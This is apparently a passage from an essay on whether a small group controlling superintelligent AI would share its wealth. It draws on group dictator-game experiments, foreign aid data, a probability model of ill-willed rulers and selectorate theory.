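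Mutual support is another cause. Someone who wants more than a fair share may feel less awkward about taking it once a colleague has suggested it. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) describes a study of three-person groups whose members first stated their own preferences and then discussed what to do. Groups competed 91% of the time when two of the three members had wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48% of the time when two had wanted to cooperate. Mutual support would remain even if outsiders were powerless, because it depends on what members say to one another.

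A group can also reduce each member's sense of responsibility. Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024), in *Nastiness in Groups*, let people pay a small sum to reduce a stranger's earnings. Doing so gained them nothing, so it measures something close to a negative goodwill weight. Among 795 Slovak students, the results depended on how the group worked:

| How people decided | Share who chose to harm the stranger |
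|---|---|
| Alone | 4% |
| In a group of three, with one member's secret choice counting for all | 13% |
| In a group of three whose members could see one another's choices | 7% |
| In a group of three that talked and decided together | 2% |

Secrecy caused the increase, since no one could tell whose choice had done the damage. Bauer and colleagues found the same increase under secrecy in a representative sample of 4,243 Slovak adults. In a further experiment, the stranger could not respond, and people could choose to help as well as to harm. Fewer people chose harm, but secrecy still increased it, so the effect would persist if the victims were powerless. A ruling committee that voted by secret ballot might therefore do more gratuitous harm than one that had to debate its decisions.

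The last cause is loyalty. *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, a 2014 meta-analysis, found a small to medium tendency for people to cooperate more with their own group than with outsiders. Loyalty can make people treat outsiders worse, especially when they have to answer to their own side. In the experiment by Wildschut and colleagues, 236 women played either for themselves or for a group of three that would split its earnings. When players expected to discuss their choices afterwards with others on their side of the room, 50% of group members competed, compared with 14% of individuals. When their choices stayed private, the figures were 26% and 17%, a gap that could be due to chance. Pinter, Insko and colleagues similarly found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders who answered to a group were more competitive than individuals.

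Accountability to colleagues therefore restrained people from pointless cruelty in one set of experiments, but in the other it encouraged them to take money that their colleagues would share. Members of a ruling group would probably be embarrassed to propose torturing anyone, but they might be just as embarrassed to propose giving away what belonged to the group.

Choosing kinder members may not solve this. According to Wildschut and Insko, people who are prone to guilt compete less than others when they act for themselves, but more when they act for a group and have its interests in mind, because they feel guilty about letting their colleagues down. Still, loyalty is a weak reason to refuse outsiders a gift that no member would miss. Loyalty would matter more if the group had a project that could absorb any amount of money, because every gift would then take money from that project.

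### Teams that give money away

Sharing by a controller is more like giving a gift than playing a prisoner's dilemma, so experiments in which teams play the dictator game are better evidence. Their results conflict on whether teams are more selfish than individuals.

In *A Laboratory Study of Group Polarisation in the Team Dictator Game*, Cason and Mui (1997) had people decide how much money to give away, both alone with $5 and in pairs with $5 per member. Individuals gave away 26.1% and pairs 27.6%, or about $1.30 and $1.38 per person. The more generous member of a pair tended to prevail.

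*Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered* (Luhan, Kocher and Sutter, 2007) found the opposite with 90 students in Innsbruck, Austria. Each student first divided €5 alone, giving €0.94 on average. The researchers then formed 30 teams of three, each with one of the more selfish students, one in the middle and one of the more generous. After an anonymous online chat, the teams gave €0.54 per member. The same students then decided alone again and gave €0.66. Twenty other students made all three decisions alone and gave €1.27, €1.17 and €1.25, so repetition by itself doesn't explain the drop.

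The chats show how the students justified giving less. In 22 of the 30 teams, someone argued for keeping more for the team. Fairness came up in 17 teams, but in 11 of them students cited it as a reason to give less. One student wrote that the recipients couldn't expect a fair share "since they wouldn't do it either".

Luhan and colleagues had thin evidence for their conclusion that the most selfish member had the most influence. The three members' original gifts together explained only 8% of the differences between teams. About a third of all the students had given nothing at first, so the most selfish members of different teams can't have differed much.

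Much of the drop may simply come from how groups combine preferences, not from any change in what the members want. The median student gave €0.50 alone, and a few generous students pulled the average up to €0.94. If three people vote, the one in the middle decides, so teams that merely voted would have given about €0.50, close to the €0.54 they did give. Voting can't explain everything, because almost all the students whose team had given less than they wanted gave less themselves the next time they decided alone.

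The setting may explain why the two experiments disagree. Cason and Mui called each pair to the front of the room and sent them into the hallway to talk face to face, whereas the Austrian students never learned who their teammates were. Members of most boards and cabinets know one another and meet in person, so Cason and Mui's experiment is probably the better comparison.

More recent experiments have found no difference between groups and individuals. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus (2022), in *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?*, asked individuals and pairs how much money to take from an association. Some knew that it was a local charity for children with cancer, and the others knew only that it was an association. People took less from the children's charity, but in both cases pairs took about as much as individuals. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus cite two other dictator-game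 studies, from 2014 and 2016, that also found no difference.

Everyone then had a chance to donate part of their own fee for taking part. People who had decided in a pair donated more than people who had decided alone. Those who had wanted their pair to take less gave more than twice as much as other people in pairs, apparently to make up for what their pair had done. A generous member of a ruling group might do the same, if the group left its members some wealth of their own.

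Of these five studies, one found teams slightly more generous, one found them clearly more selfish and three found no difference. Even the Austrian result, in which teams gave 43% less than their members had given alone, would not ruin the case for cheap sharing. If a controller with a goodwill weight of 0.01 and an income of $120 quadrillion gave 43% less, everyone would still receive about $85,000 a year. Groups that give nothing are a greater danger, but 40% of the teams gave nothing, only slightly more than the 34% of students who did so alone.

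### What rich countries give to poor ones

Foreign aid is a real case in which groups can help outsiders at small cost. Rich countries gave an average of 0.33% of national income in 2024. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Norway gave about 1%, the United States gave about 0.22%, and only four countries reached the United Nations target of 0.7%. About an eighth of the total was spent on refugees inside the donor countries, which the rules allow governments to count as aid.

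Governments then cut aid sharply. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, and Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. In mid-2025 the OECD forecast that total aid would fall by 9% to 17% that year, and several large donors planned further cuts for 2026. A 17% fall would reduce aid as a share of donors' national income from its 2024 level to about 0.27%.

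The cuts suggest that groups readily stop giving to outsiders when they want the money for themselves. Foreigners can't vote in the donor country, so a politician who cuts aid loses few supporters. But if a controller with an annual income of $120 quadrillion gave away even 0.33% of it, that would provide almost $50,000 a year for every person on Earth.

Electorates also differ from small ruling groups in that many voters don't know how little aid costs. In a 2010 poll by WorldPublicOpinion.org, the median American thought that aid took 25% of the federal budget and that 10% would be about right, when the true figure was about 1%. Someone who opposes aid because they think it takes a quarter of the budget isn't knowingly refusing to give a small share. A ruling group of five would know exactly how much it was refusing to give. Governments also give aid to win allies and trade, which a controller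 wouldn't need, so part of the 0.33% is not evidence of goodwill.

### Whether a group averages out its worst member

Seth Herd thinks a small group would be safer than a single ruler. In a footnote to *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he argues that roughly averaging the desires of several reasonably cooperative people would "eliminate most of the risk of getting truly horrible values in charge".

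Suppose that 3% of people are ill-willed, meaning that they want others to suffer. The estimate of how common such people are is very uncertain, so 3% is only an example. A single ruler picked at random has a 3% chance of being one of them. If five people picked at random rule by majority vote, at least three must be ill-willed for cruelty to win. The chance of that is

10(0.03)³(0.97)² + 5(0.03)⁴(0.97) + (0.03)⁵ ≈ 0.026%

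or about 1 in 3,900. A group of five therefore cuts the risk by a factor of more than 100, which is a very large gain for such a simple safeguard.

Other ways of sharing power give different results. If all five members must agree before the group does anything, the chance that they will agree on cruelty is about 1 in 41 million. But a single ill-willed member could then veto every gift, and the chance of having at least one is 14%. If each member instead controls a fifth of the world's wealth, one decent member is enough to support everybody. With a goodwill weight of 0.01, that member alone would give each person about $30,000 a year. But there is the same 14% chance that at least one member is ill-willed, and that member would have a fifth of the world's wealth to spend on hurting people.

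A group is a good safeguard against a sadist, but it also makes it less likely that an exceptionally generous person will decide. A majority vote gives power to the median member, and in the Austrian experiment the median participant was much less generous than the average.

The calculation assumes that the five are drawn independently from the population, but real allies are not. They may all have come through the same contest. If that contest raised the rate of ill will among winners from 3% to 15%, a majority of five would be ill-willed 2.7% of the time. That is much lower than the 15% risk from a single ruler, but about 100 times the risk for a group of five at the 3% rate.

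Leaders also choose their allies. Suppose that a decent leader picks four allies who are ill-willed at the ordinary rate of 3%, while an ill-willed leader picks allies who are ill-willed half the time, because decent people refuse to serve or would obstruct the leader. The chance that most of the five are ill-willed is then about 2.1%, compared with 3% for a single ruler, so most of the benefit of having a group is lost. Hayek expected a similar pattern in dictatorships.

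A controlling group also has to stay together. Herd's argument assumes an AI that would keep members from gaining anything by fighting each other for power. Without such an AI, one member can be enough to destroy the group. In the summer of 1924, after Lenin's death, the Soviet Union's highest committee had seven full members, including Stalin. By the end of 1940, the other six were dead. The Soviet state had executed four, one of Stalin's agents had murdered Trotsky in Mexico, and the sixth had shot himself, expecting arrest.

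An AI that enforced the original bargain could have stopped this, which is an advantage over any written constitution. But the members would have to install it before any of them became strong enough to refuse, and a member who expected to win the struggle would have a reason to delay.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

*Selectorate theory* offers another reason to expect groups to share, one that doesn't depend on kindness. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders mainly want to stay in power. Every leader needs a *winning coalition*, the people whose support keeps the leader in office. Its members come from the *selectorate*, everyone who has some say in choosing the leader.

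A leader can reward the coalition with private payments or with public goods that benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend, and that it would buy a clean water system worth $1,000 to each inhabitant. With W supporters, private payments come to $100 million divided by W. The water system pleases supporters more when

$1,000 > $100 million / W

which means when W is above 100,000. A general who depends on 100 officers will give them $1 million each, while a president who needs millions of votes will build the water system. Neither has to care about anybody.

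A leader can also keep more of the money when the selectorate, the pool of potential supporters, is much larger than the coalition the leader needs. If a leader needs 10 supporters out of 1,000 candidates, anyone who deserts to a rival has only about a 1 in 100 chance of a place in the rival's coalition, so supporters will stay loyal for little pay.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Democracies, which have large coalitions, tend to provide more public goods than dictatorships. But in 2008 the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that many of the book's statistical results disappear when the analysis properly adjusts for how democratic each country is. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues replied with new tests and stood by the theory.

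Selectorate theory is reassuring about a controller who still needs many people's support, such as an elected government whose AI systems obey the law. Herd also thinks a ruling group would be much better if some democratic process directed it. Selectorate theory is less reassuring about a board of five. Each member needs only two others to win a vote, so the easiest way to win is to offer those two something, and AI reduces the need for supporters outside the board.

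Yet the theory doesn't predict that such a group would be stingy. Leaders who can satisfy a small coalition cheaply have a lot of money left over, and Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues recognise that some spend it on the public while others steal it. A controller who could buy all the support they needed with a tiny fraction of their income would have almost all of it left. The theory doesn't determine how that money would be used, so its use would depend on the goodwill of the people in control.

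A leader who depends on a large coalition still has more reason to share some things than others. Once an AI has designed a cure for a disease, sharing it with the whole world may take nothing from the leader's supporters, but sending $15,000 a year to people outside the coalition would use money that could have gone to them. A controller who wanted only to please a national electorate might therefore give foreigners the cure but not the income.
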